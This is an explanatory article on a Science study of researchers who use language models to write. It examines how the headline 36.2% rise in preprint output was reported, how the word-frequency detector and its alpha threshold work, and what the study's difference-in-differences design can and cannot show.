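# Do Researchers Who Write with Language Models Publish a Third More Papers?

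## What the study found and how the figure was reported

Large language models (LLMs) are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that can write and rewrite prose. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in late 2022, and researchers soon began using it on their papers. In December 2025, a group at Cornell University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported in the journal *Science* that authors who started using an LLM then posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, the largest server for unreviewed papers, than similar authors who did not. News outlets rounded this to "a third more papers", and the figure became part of the debate over whether AI is flooding science with weak work.

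### Preprints, peer review and the cost of one more paper

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. arXiv has hosted preprints since 1991, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. bioRxiv, which Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory founded in 2013, hosts them for biology. The Social Science Research Network (SSRN), which dates from 1994, covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Preprints are easy to post. Gizmodo's *Despair-Inducing Analysis Shows AI Eroding the Reliability of Science Publishing* (2026) says that an arXiv moderator gives each submission a quick check. Other researchers can read a preprint long before a journal publishes it.

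Journals and conferences are slower because they check more. An editor reads the manuscript first and can refuse it immediately (a desk rejection). Otherwise the editor sends it out for peer review, in which several researchers in the same field report on whether the work is sound and worth publishing. Reviewers mostly do this unpaid, on top of their own research, and complaints about the load are old. The historian Alex Csiszar told The Atlantic that editors in the early nineteenth century were already writing about unmanageable volumes of manuscripts (quoted in Price, 2026). Peer review arose partly so that those editors could share the work.

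Referees for the 2024 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, wrote about 28,000 reports on 7,243 submissions, nearly four per paper. An LLM can cut the hours an author spends on a manuscript, but the manuscript still needs about four referees unless editors reject more submissions without review. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, described the strain on reviewing at *Organization Science*, a journal they edit. Submissions there had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release while quality had fallen, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026).

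Totals like that one are hard to interpret, since submissions also go up when more people take up research. Papers per author is a better measure of how LLMs affect the people who use them, and it is the one used in the *Science* study.

### The study

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 18 December 2025. Its six authors include Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on the three servers between January 2018 and June 2024, and followed about half a million researchers month by month. The last two columns below split the researchers by first language, which the team guessed from the researchers' names and the countries of their institutions.

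| Server | Preprints collected | Researchers followed | Rise in output, all adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 1.2 million | 302,474 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 221,000 | 183,255 | 52.9% | 89.3% | between 23.7% and 46.2% |
| SSRN | 676,000 | 19,621 | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

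These percentages come from only some of the 2.1 million preprints. On arXiv, the team excluded every paper in five AI categories, including machine learning and computer vision, because AI research was growing so fast that the growth could have been mistaken for an effect of LLMs. That left 859,000 papers. On SSRN, they kept the 394,000 papers that authors had submitted directly and dropped those that had come in through journals. They also followed only researchers with at least four works between 2018 and 2021. So the 36.2% figure applies to people with a publication record who work mostly outside AI, and not, for example, to a doctoral student who posted a first paper in 2023.

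Kusumegi and colleagues report three findings:

- Adopters, meaning authors with at least one abstract that a statistical detector flagged as LLM-assisted, posted more preprints from then on, by the percentages in the table.
- Elaborate prose went with a better chance of later publication in papers written without an LLM, and with a worse chance in papers written with one.
- Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average 0.379 years younger and slightly less cited by others.

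The citation finding has some separate support from arXiv's web logs. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gained a GPT-4 chatbot in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues compared readers who reached arXiv from Bing with readers who came from Google, before and after that date. Relative to Google's readers, Bing's opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the works they opened were about two months newer. An advantage of this comparison is that it doesn't require guessing from a person's prose whether an LLM was involved. The team measured how old and how well cited the references were, and whether they were books. It did not measure whether they were the right references to cite, so the findings don't fully support the statement in Euronews (2025) that AI tools appear to help researchers find "better references".

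Kusumegi and colleagues vary in how strong a claim they make about output. In the summary of their *Science* article, they write that LLM use "accelerates manuscript output", which is a causal claim. Later in the article, they call the result an association and concede that a causal reading needs assumptions that are "difficult to satisfy". In the version they posted themselves, they are blunter: "we do not provide causal identification". Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) have since argued that the study's method of dating adoption would produce a rise even if LLMs had no effect.

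### From 36.2% to "a third"

The Atlantic gave the increase as about 33 percent in "Science Is Drowning in AI Slop", published no later than 22 January 2026. Gizmodo then gave it as 33 percent, citing The Atlantic. The paper itself does not contain that figure. The most likely explanation is that a writer rounded 36.2% to a third and then converted a third to 33%.

Three points hardly matter here. The choice of server matters more, because arXiv has the lowest of the three figures. A reporter who had started from SSRN could have written "60 percent more papers" with equal justification, and other outlets did pick other numbers:

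- Euronews, in a report of 31 December 2025, gave 40 to nearly 90 percent for scientists at some Asian institutions, which matches the fifth column of the table.
- AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, a magazine article from February 2026 built on an interview with the Berkeley coauthor Mathijs de Vaan, put the gain at between 30% and 80%.
- Nature, in a February 2026 article that Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* excerpted, used the top of the range, "as much as 89.3%".

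The authors are partly responsible for the spread. The abstract of their posted version gives only a range, from 23.7% to 89.3% "depending on scientific field and author background", and both ends are figures for subgroups.

By February the study was part of wider coverage of AI slop, much of it about machine-learning conferences. A typical example is MEXC's *Researchers say AI “slop” is distorting science, push for mandatory disclosure* (2026), an article that the cryptocurrency exchange reposted on 1 February. It is a weak source, but its numbers are the kind that circulated: submissions to the NeurIPS conference rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and a text-analysis company estimated that AI had generated 21% of ICLR's peer reviews in full. The *Science* study does not appear in it. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded machine learning, among other fields, before calculating the 36.2%,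 so that figure can't be a measure of the growth in conference submissions, although a reader who saw both stories in the same month would naturally take it as one.

### What the figure compares

The coverage also gave the impression that LLM users generate papers by machine. MEXC mentions an author who submitted more than 100 papers in a year, and Gizmodo wrote of scientists using LLMs "to generate plausible-looking papers". The data may include such people, but the study does not separate them from other LLM users. It counts authors as adopters from their first flagged abstract, and the detector flags an abstract when it estimates that an LLM wrote or rewrote more than a tenth of the sentences. A researcher who asked ChatGPT to smooth the English of a single abstract in March 2023 could well count as an adopter from that month until the end of the data.

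"Adopters" here are people whose name is on at least one abstract with the statistical marks of an LLM, which is a much larger and more ordinary group than the coverage suggests. The detector works on the text and cannot identify which coauthor used the LLM, so a researcher can be counted as an adopter because a colleague used one. An author who heavily edits the LLM's output will probably escape detection and be counted as a non-adopter.

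Kusumegi and colleagues measured how much each adopter's monthly output changed after the first flagged paper, and compared this with the change among authors with no flagged papers over a comparable period. Gizmodo instead presented the 33 percent as how many more papers LLM users produced than non-users, which is a second misreading.

The two comparisons can give opposite answers. If future adopters post six papers a year and everyone else posts four, both before and after ChatGPT, adopters post 50% more papers throughout, but a comparison of changes gives zero. If adopters instead start at three papers a year and climb to just over four, while everyone else stays at five, adopters still post fewer papers than non-adopters, but the comparison of changes gives a rise of more than a third. The study compares changes, which is the better approach because productive people may simply be quicker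 to try new tools. In a plain count of papers, their existing higher output would look like an effect of the tool.

The 36.2% increase applies only to authors who adopted language models, so it does not mean that arXiv received a third more papers. If a fifth of authors adopted them and had previously been about as productive as everyone else, the total would rise by about 7%. The actual increase could be smaller still, because the study counts preprints separately for each author, and one paper with five authors can raise the output of all five.

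The data stop in June 2024, and Kusumegi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model from the first ChatGPT generation, to generate the detector's examples of machine writing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came later. So did "deep research" tools, which search and summarise the literature, and agents that carry out parts of a research project by themselves. According to the article that Briefly excerpted, in early 2026 Raphael Wimmer of the University of Regensburg needed 54 seconds with an OpenAI tool called Prism to write up an experiment he had never performed. Kusumegi and colleagues expect the effects of newer systems to "dwarf" the ones they measured, but they cannot test that forecast with their data.

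arXiv's growth since then is at least compatible with the finding. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that submissions doubled in the two years to October 2026. arXiv took in 42,000 new papers that October despite a new cap on submissions per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Even a 36% gain for every author would not double submissions, so more people must be posting, or the newer tools must be raising output more than the old ones did. The study's data end in June 2024, so they can't show how much each contributed.

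## How the study detects LLM use in an abstract

Authors rarely say when an LLM has helped them write. Liang, Zhang and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen computer science papers posted on arXiv in February 2024 and found two that disclosed using an LLM (*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, 2025). Kusumegi and colleagues therefore had to infer LLM use from the wording of each abstract, and their figures for research output depend on how accurate that inference is.

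The study adapted a method that Liang and colleagues had developed for large collections of documents. The method relies on LLMs using some words far more often than people do. In computer science abstracts, the most extreme cases were "realm", "intricate", "showcasing" and "pivotal". These words had been rare since at least 2010 and suddenly became frequent in 2023.

### Calculating alpha

Kusumegi and colleagues prepared separate training data for each server. They drew 2,000 abstracts at random from every month between January and October 2022, about 20,000 in all, and treated them as human writing because ChatGPT did not exist yet. Then they had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one. The two sets cover the same research, so differences in wording come from the model, not the topic.

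For every word $t$, the team estimated $p_t$, the share of human sentences that contain it, and $q_t$, the share of GPT-3.5's sentences that do. In an invented example, "intricate" occurs in one human sentence in 1,000 and one LLM sentence in 100. Finding the word in a sentence then multiplies the odds that an LLM wrote it by 10. If the word is absent, the odds are multiplied by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, which barely changes them.

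Multiplying over the whole vocabulary gives the probability of a sentence $s$ under human word use, $P$, and under LLM word use, $Q$:

$$P(s)=\prod_{t\in s}p_t\prod_{t\notin s}(1-p_t),\qquad Q(s)=\prod_{t\in s}q_t\prod_{t\notin s}(1-q_t)$$

If $Q/P$ is above 1, the wording is more typical of GPT-3.5's versions than of the originals. Word order doesn't affect the ratio. The multiplication also treats each word as independent evidence, so a stock phrase like "plays a pivotal role" is counted several times, which tends to make the ratios more extreme than they should be.

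The last step assumes that each sentence in the abstract comes from an LLM with probability alpha and from a person with probability 1 − alpha. The detector's estimate is the alpha, between 0 and 1, that makes the abstract as a whole most probable:

$$\hat\alpha=\arg\max_{\alpha}\sum_i\log\big((1-\alpha)P(s_i)+\alpha Q(s_i)\big)$$

Take an abstract of five sentences, four with a $Q/P$ ratio of 0.5 and one with a ratio of 8. Dividing each term by $P$ doesn't move the maximum, and it leaves

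$$4\log(1-0.5\alpha)+\log(1+7\alpha)$$

This peaks where $2/(1-0.5\alpha)=7/(1+7\alpha)$, which gives an alpha of 2/7, or about 0.29, well above the study's threshold of 0.1. A single sentence is therefore enough to flag the abstract, even though the other four look human-written. Even a ratio of 3.7 in the fifth sentence would have been enough.

The evidence for that 0.29 is weak, because the abstract is only about 1.6 times as probable at an alpha of 0.29 as at an alpha of zero, which means no LLM use. Length also affects the result. If the same abstract had five more sentences with a ratio of 0.5, the best alpha would drop to 0.07 and the paper would not be flagged.

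In a large collection, odd sentences like this average out. Liang and colleagues tested their version on batches of 30,000 sentences, with known shares of LLM text from 0 to 25%, and its estimates were never off by more than 3.5 percentage points. They state that the method does not detect individual cases of use. Kusumegi and colleagues apply it to one abstract at a time, often with fewer than ten sentences, and the 3.5-point figure does not measure its accuracy on such short texts.

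### Why the threshold is 0.1

When Kusumegi and colleagues plotted the alphas of abstracts posted after ChatGPT's release, they got two humps, one close to zero and one well above it. No standard curve fits the plot, so no formula gives the best dividing line. They put it at 0.1, roughly one standard deviation below the mean of the upper hump. (For the ICLR conference papers they used 0.15.)

The team then checked this choice by dividing each alpha value's frequency among abstracts from 2023 onwards by its frequency among abstracts from 2022. The ratio is above 1 for alphas higher than about 0.1, meaning that abstracts with those values became more common after ChatGPT's release, and below 1 for lower alphas. The check probably makes the detector look a little better than it is, because the team had trained it on many of the 2022 abstracts.

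An alpha of 0.1 is a sensible threshold, but a lenient one. Abstracts with an alpha of exactly 0.1 were as common in 2022, when people wrote nearly all abstracts, as they were later. If a fifth of later abstracts involved an LLM, and human writing hadn't changed, then four-fifths of the later abstracts at exactly 0.1 would still be human work. That proportion falls as alpha rises, but many flagged papers have fairly low alphas. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, their reply to Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, report that 14.7% of papers have an alpha above 0.1 and 5.4% have one above 0.5, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged papers lie in between. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would drop those papers, including many real cases of partial LLM use, and would change the estimated rise in output.

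### Agreement with other detectors

To validate alpha, Kusumegi and colleagues correlated it with other measures of LLM use. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| Alpha compared with | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero, a commercial neural-network detector | 0.64 | | |
| The Biber detector, which combines many features of language | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
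| Alpha from a detector trained on an older GPT-3.5 model | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Alpha from a detector trained on Meta's Llama 2 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Alpha measured on the paper's introduction | 0.59 | 0.45 | |

The comparison with GPTZero is the most reassuring of these checks. In a sample of 21,000 arXiv papers, those above the alpha threshold were about 12 times as likely as the rest to get a GPTZero probability above one half. The two detectors work quite differently, so they are unlikely to agree by accident. They could still share some mistakes, such as flagging the same kind of polished human prose.

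The Biber correlations are weak, and the one for bioRxiv is close to zero. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute this to the Biber detector missing light LLM use. When they mixed human and LLM text in known proportions, Biber and GPTZero detected only the heavily machine-written samples, while alpha also detected partial use. Their explanation is plausible, but a detector that reacts to light use will also react more to chance variation, and a correlation of 0.15 can't show whether alpha is detecting light use or noise.

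The detectors trained on other models expose a problem with alpha, the study's measure of LLM use. They apply the same method to the same abstracts and differ only in their training examples, which came from another LLM and, for Llama 2, from more detailed prompts. Yet the correlations between the detectors' alphas stay below 0.6, even between two versions of GPT-3.5. The older version also gave higher alphas overall, and the team had to raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 for both alternatives. Alpha is therefore a score whose scale depends on the model and prompt used to produce the training data, so an alpha of 0.2 can't literally mean that an LLM wrote a fifth of the sentences.

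The study detects LLM use from abstracts alone, so introductions help show whether researchers also use LLMs elsewhere in their papers. Kusumegi and colleagues extracted 217,798 introductions from arXiv papers and 146,723 from bioRxiv papers, and found lower alphas there than in the abstracts. In *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found almost the same abstract–introduction correlation, 0.595, using their own word-frequency classifier on 2,408 arXiv papers. Researchers who use an LLM on the abstract seem to use it elsewhere too. But part of the correlation must come from personal style, because someone who naturally writes "efficacy" and "utilization" will do so in both places, with or without an LLM.

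Better evidence comes from references rather than wording, because LLMs sometimes cite works that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, searched for these fake references. On arXiv, papers with higher estimated LLM use had more of them, and the correlation across subfields was 0.44. A score that picked up only writing style would be unlikely to predict fake references.

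All these checks support alpha as a measure for groups of papers. Judging a single paper requires knowing how often a flag is wrong. Correlations don't measure that, and none of the checks uses real abstracts whose authors had said how they wrote them. Even a good detector can often be wrong when it flags a paper, because most papers in the data are human work. If 80 of every 100 abstracts are human-written and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those 80, then 4 of the roughly 15 papers it flags, more than a quarter, are false positives.

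### Missed users and false adopters

An LLM user can escape detection just by replacing "delve" and "pivotal" by hand. Liang and colleagues cite research in which writers tried to remove such words because peer reviewers had begun to read "delve" as a hint that the author was not a native English speaker. The detector also misses researchers who used an LLM only for the methods section or the code.

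Light editing may leave too few traces to detect. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread abstracts, their estimate rose by only about one percentage point. But their training examples were paragraphs that an LLM had written from an outline, while Kusumegi and colleagues used rewritten abstracts, so the *Science* detector may respond more to rewording.

The detector can also make the opposite error and flag text written by a human. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) rebuilt the detector, since the original prompt and training examples are not public, and ran it on abstracts from before ChatGPT. It flagged enough of them for the team to repeat the whole output analysis on "adopters" from 2021 and early 2022. These errors never show up in the study itself because only papers posted after December 2022 can count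 as LLM-assisted.

AI detectors may wrongly flag the work of people who write in a second language. Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), describes a test of seven widely used detectors that misclassified more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. That bias may not carry over to a detector built on word frequencies. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) searched biomedical papers from 2022 for a set of words that LLMs favour. They found at least one of the words in 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and in 79% of papers from elsewhere. If anything, such a detector seems more likely to flag native speakers by mistake.

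When an abstract is flagged, the flag also applies to coauthors who did not write the text. Many bioRxiv papers state who did what, and Kusumegi and colleagues used 53,428 of these statements to see who had done the writing. Among first and last authors, 84% reported a leading role in it, compared with 20% of the others. Most authors in the middle of a long list are therefore counted as "adopters" because of text somebody else drafted. When the team counted only the main writers as adopters, the rise in output on bioRxiv stayed about the same. The problem is smaller in fields where papers most often have a single author, and the rise there was 25.1%. That is still substantial, though these fields may differ from the rest in other ways.

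Finally, the detector will go out of date, because it was trained on LLM prose from one GPT-3.5 model and human prose from 2022. DeHaan and colleagues expect this type of detection to become harder as researchers use a wider variety of models. Human vocabulary also changes. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that people may pick up words from the LLM text they read, or avoid those words so as not to sound like a machine. Contaldi (2026) expects detectors to be least reliable for agents that write the analysis code and produce the results as well as the prose, and does not use detectors in an analysis of arXiv's growth. This is a modest problem for papers up to June 2024, when the study's data end, but anyone who ran the same detector on papers from 2026 would have to retrain it first.

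### How common LLM-written text has become

Estimates of LLM use across a whole population of papers don't require identifying which researchers used an LLM, and they are more reliable. The table gives the main ones. The first four rows count sentences. The others count papers, and their numbers are much higher because a paper is included if any of the text examined shows traces of LLM use.

| Papers | Period | Estimate | Share of | Source |
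| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv computer science, abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% | sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| arXiv electrical engineering, abstracts | September 2024 | 18.0% | sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| Nature-group journals, abstracts | September 2024 | 8.9% | sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| arXiv mathematics, abstracts | September 2024 | 7.7% | sentences | Liang and colleagues |
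| Biomedical papers, abstracts | 2024 | 31% | papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers, abstracts | December 2025 | 68% | papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers, full text | 2024 | 52% | papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers, full text | December 2025 | 89% | papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |

Liang and colleagues used the mixture model to analyse 1.1 million papers. It gave values between 2.4% and 3.4% in these four fields for November 2022, before LLM use could have been common, so each of the first four rows should be reduced by that much. They also found that the method overestimates the amount of LLM text when it is rare and underestimates it when it is common.

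Holzwarth and colleagues track how many papers contain a given word and extend its trend from 2018–2022 forward, without generating any LLM text. On that trend, "these" would have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so LLMs were used in at least 17/67 of those, or 25%. This is a minimum because LLMs can also write abstracts without "these". Using a large set of such words, at least one of which appears in nearly every LLM-assisted text, raises the minimum until it is close to the true share. In simulations where the true share was known, the estimate was within two percentage points of it.

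The 89% estimate's main weakness is that it assumes human vocabulary would have stayed on trend for three years. If scientists now use "these" and "potential" more often because they read LLM prose, the estimate is too high. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small, citing a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used LLMs for help with writing. The mixture model has a worse problem, since two teams that applied it to computer science abstracts from early 2024, using different prompts and models to produce the training text, got 18% and 35%.

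The amount of LLM text varies both within papers and between them. In passages of equal length from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found traces of it in 68% of discussion sections and 32% of methods sections. For 2025 as a whole, they estimated that 82% of full papers from China and 28% from the United Kingdom contained such traces. On arXiv, review articles, which summarise other people's research, have a higher share of LLM text than ordinary papers. But there are far fewer reviews, and *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that computer science has almost six times as many LLM-generated ordinary papers as LLM-generated reviews.

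The *Science* detector flags 14.7% of papers, which is broadly in line with these population estimates for 2023 and early 2024. This is somewhat reassuring, but false flags and missed users can cancel out in the total and still leave errors in the data on individual authors.

The growth since then also makes the study harder to repeat on newer papers. If 68% of abstracts contain LLM text, and use is independent from one paper to the next, an author with three papers has only about a 3% chance of having no LLM text in any of their abstracts. Almost every active biomedical researcher would be an adopter, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with.

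## From flagged abstracts to a 36 percent increase

The detector flags papers, but the 36.2% figure is about researchers, so Kusumegi and colleagues had to decide which papers belonged to the same author, when each adopter started using an LLM, and whom to compare the adopters with.

### The author panel

The team built a panel for each server, a table with one row per author per month showing how many preprints the author posted. The panels cover the 30 months from January 2022 to June 2024, including most of a year before ChatGPT. They include only authors with at least four papers from 2018 to 2021, and the arXiv counts leave out the five AI categories.

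The four-paper rule gives a more reliable baseline, but people chosen for a productive few years will on average be less productive later, because some of them leave research or run out of funding. The panel's output would probably decline even if nobody had used an LLM, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading.

The team counted everyone listed on a flagged paper as an adopter, starting in the month of that person's first flagged paper. It assumed that adopters kept using LLMs from then on, whether or not the detector flagged their later abstracts. The comparison group was everyone with no flagged paper by June 2024. These authors had no adoption date, so the team gave each of them a random one between January 2023 and June 2024. This defined "six months before" and "six months after" for them too.

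A researcher who stopped posting at the end of 2022 has no later papers to flag and so always ends up in the comparison group of non-adopters, which lowers that group's output from 2023 on.

arXiv has the further problem of telling authors apart. The team treated identical names as the same person, but 24.5% of arXiv's author records give only initials for the first name, compared with under 2% on the other two servers. Every "Y. Wang" therefore becomes part of one very productive researcher, and someone who signs sometimes as "Anna" and sometimes as "A." becomes two people. As a check, the team repeated the analysis with full names only, using the author identifiers in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications. Output still rose after adoption, but by less. Kusumegi and colleagues suspect that OpenAlex wrongly merges some authors, which is possible, though it's also possible that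 the original method exaggerates the rise.

The number of authors behind the result is also a little unclear. The methods section lists 302,474 for arXiv, but the caption of the main result lists 109,965. Renault and colleagues, who worked with the study's published data, put the arXiv panel at about 100,000 authors, so the 36.2% is probably based on the smaller number. The regression can't use authors who posted nothing in the 30 months, which may explain part of the gap.

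### Comparing changes month by month

The study uses difference-in-differences, which Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* with the example of American divorce law. Some states began letting one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent before other states did. A researcher can take the change in the divorce rate in states that changed the law and subtract the change over the same years in states that didn't. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all the states equally.

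Kusumegi and colleagues do this with papers, comparing proportional changes. Suppose 100 future adopters post 20 papers a month before adoption and 22 after it, while 100 non-adopters go from 20 to 16. Adopters' output rises by 10% and non-adopters' output falls by 20%. The ratio is 1.10/0.80 = 1.375, so the estimated increase is 37.5%. The published 36.2% could likewise come partly from a decline among non-adopters, and not entirely from adopters posting more than they used to.

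An event study splits the comparison up by month. It estimates one difference for each month before and after adoption, which shows when a change began. In a lightly tidied notation, the study's model is

$$E[y_{it}]=\exp\Big(a_i+\lambda_t+\sum_{k\neq-1}\beta_k D^k_{it}+\sum_{k\neq-1}\gamma_k D^k_{it}\,\text{Treated}_i\Big)$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of preprints that author $i$ posted in month $t$, and the other terms work as follows:

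- $a_i$ is an author effect. It absorbs everything about a person that stays constant, such as working in a field where people publish a lot.
- $\lambda_t$ is a month effect, which absorbs whatever moves all authors together, such as a quiet August.
- $D^k_{it}$ equals 1 if month $t$ is $k$ months after the author's adoption date, real or random, and 0 otherwise. The $\beta_k$ therefore describe the course of output around that date for everyone.
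- $\text{Treated}_i$ equals 1 for adopters. Each $\gamma_k$ is the extra change among adopters, measured against the month just before adoption ($k=-1$).

To get the headline figure, the team replaced the separate $\gamma_k$ with a single $\gamma$ for all months after adoption. They left out the adoption month because an adopter has, by definition, posted at least one paper in it.

The model uses an exponential because it is a Poisson regression, the usual choice for counts. It suits these data better than an ordinary regression because authors on arXiv averaged about 0.2 papers a month in 2022, so most monthly counts must be zeros. The exponential also makes effects proportional, so the same $\gamma$ means more extra papers for a prolific author than for an occasional one.

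As Renault and colleagues describe it, the design is also "stacked", meaning that authors who adopted in the same month form a cohort. The regression compares each cohort with the non-adopters who were randomly assigned that month, and gives each cohort its own month effects. This avoids a known problem with staggered adoption, in which early adopters end up in the comparison group for late adopters.

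$\gamma$ measures the effect of LLMs only if adopters' output, had they never adopted, would have changed in the same proportion as everyone else's. Nobody can observe that directly. The usual partial check is whether the two groups' output moved together before adoption. If it did, the $\gamma_k$ for those months should be close to zero. Unlike in the divorce example, where a legislature sets the date of a new law, an adoption date here comes from the same papers that the study counts. Renault and colleagues base their objection on this difference.

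### Extra papers, and whether 36.2% should be 43.6%

Kusumegi and colleagues also ran a linear version of the model, which gives the increase as a number of papers. The table shows it next to the published percentages.

| Server | Published increase | Increase if that figure is an unconverted coefficient | Extra papers per year, linear model | Average papers per author in 2022 | Extra papers as a share of that average |
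| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.6% | 0.83 | 2.38 | 35% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 69.7% | 0.66 | 1.65 | 40% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 81.8% | 0.55 | 1.83 | 30% |

The linear model's estimate for arXiv is one extra paper about every 14 months. This is far less than the output of people in press stories who submit a hundred papers a year.

The two models' estimates agree well for arXiv but poorly for SSRN, which has the largest percentage increase and the smallest increase in number of papers. Both SSRN figures can be right only if adopters would have posted about 0.9 papers a year without LLMs, half the 2022 average. This could be true if SSRN authors were posting much less by 2023, or if adopters there were already less productive than average. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that the linear model assumes normally distributed data, which monthly paper counts are not. The Poisson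 percentages are the better estimates, but the mismatch is a reason to put little weight on the ranking of the three servers.

The third column concerns a possible error in the published numbers. Poisson regression coefficients are in log points, so a coefficient of $b$ means a proportional change of $e^b-1$. The two are nearly equal when $b$ is small, but a coefficient of 0.362 means an increase of 43.6%. If 36.2% is already the converted figure, the coefficient was 0.309.

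Several details suggest that nobody did the conversion. The *Science* article calls 36.2% an estimated coefficient. The supplement prints the same result as 0.362 in its table of thresholds, and another table gives similar decimals with standard errors in brackets, the way regression software reports raw coefficients. Renault and colleagues rebuilt the analysis and got an average monthly coefficient of 0.36, which is closer to 0.362 than to 0.309. Their result is only a rough guide, because they used a rebuilt detector and averaged the monthly coefficients instead of estimating a single one. But the supplement also labels its decimals "productivity boosts", and the main figure has a percentage axis. Kusumegi and colleagues give many of their results in log points in their 2026 reply, but they don't return to the original figure.

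No source settles the question, but the published percentages seem more likely to be unconverted coefficients. If so, "a third more papers" should have been "over two-fifths more", and the highest published estimate would rise from 89.3% to 144%. Converting the coefficients doesn't affect whether there is an increase, and the possible bias from dating adoption by the first flagged paper is a more serious problem for estimating its size. The estimates below appear as the study prints them, as decimals or percentages.

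### How the estimate changes with the threshold

The choice of alpha threshold decides who counts as an adopter and from when, and the estimates are sensitive to it.

| Alpha needed to count as LLM-assisted | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.05 | 0.371 | 0.598 | 0.612 |
| Above 0.1 (the study's choice) | 0.362 | 0.529 | 0.598 |
| Above 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.564 |
| Above 0.2 | 0.297 | 0.330 | 0.532 |
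| Above 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.158 | 0.425 |
| Above 0.5, without authors whose status is unclear | 0.375 | 0.637 | 0.719 |

All the estimates are positive, and the team reports that they are statistically significant. But from the loosest threshold to the strictest, the arXiv estimate falls by almost half and the bioRxiv estimate by nearly three-quarters. At a threshold of 0.5, the bioRxiv estimate is lower than the arXiv one, so the finding that biologists gained more than physicists and mathematicians depends on the threshold the team chose.

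Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the decline at stricter thresholds to real LLM users being counted in the comparison group. With a threshold of 0.5, an author whose abstracts score 0.3 counts as a non-adopter, or as someone who adopts later. This shrinks the difference between the groups, even though a stricter threshold also removes false flags, which should by itself make the effect larger.

They tested this explanation by excluding the unclear cases, and the last row of the table shows the results. In that row, an adopter has a paper above 0.5 and no earlier paper between 0.1 and 0.5, and a non-adopter has no paper above 0.1. The estimates rise again, to slightly above the original ones, as we would expect if the explanation were right.

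Another possible reason for the decline, according to Renault and colleagues, is that the bias from dating adoption by the first flag gets smaller when fewer papers are flagged. We can't use the last row to decide between the two explanations, because its rule still requires adopters to have had no abstract above 0.1 before the one that made them adopters. The bias should therefore return along with the larger estimate.

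The event studies at high thresholds also show output starting to rise before the first flagged paper. Kusumegi and colleagues take this as a sign that a strict detector flags authors only after they have been using an LLM for some months. That is reasonable, but output would also rise before adoption if people turned to LLMs because they were already writing more papers.

### Other ways of counting

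Many of the study's other checks test whether teamwork explains the increase. If researchers simply joined larger teams after 2022, each person's paper count would rise even if the total number of papers didn't. One check therefore gave each author of a paper with $n$ authors only $1/n$ of the credit, and the results hardly changed on any of the three servers. They also stayed about the same when only papers on which the researcher was first or last author counted, the positions that usually go to the people who led the work. Another check counted all papers but treated only the first and last authors of a flagged paper as adopters, and the rise was similar. Larger teams and honorary authorship therefore don't explain the increase.

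Putting the AI papers back raises the arXiv estimate from 0.362 to 0.476. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that leaving them out makes the headline figure conservative, which is true for arXiv as a whole. But the team excluded these papers to avoid counting growth in AI research, and the higher estimate probably includes some of it. The results were largely the same when the team used two other lists of AI categories, one of them based on which categories authors most often combine on a single paper.

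The estimated rise varies somewhat with the detection method. It remained when the team required GPTZero to also classify an adopter's first flagged paper as probably AI-written. It was slightly smaller when the team scored introductions instead of abstracts on bioRxiv. The Biber detector also gave slightly smaller estimates, and with it, output on bioRxiv and SSRN seemed to jump before the adoption month, much as it did with the high alpha thresholds.

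The increase appears in most fields. The team assigned each arXiv author to the category in which that person had published most before 2022, then estimated the change separately for 148 categories. It was positive in 138, including all 86 that had at least 200 authors. A few fast-moving or unusual fields therefore can't explain the result, but a flaw in the method still could, because it would raise the estimates in every field.

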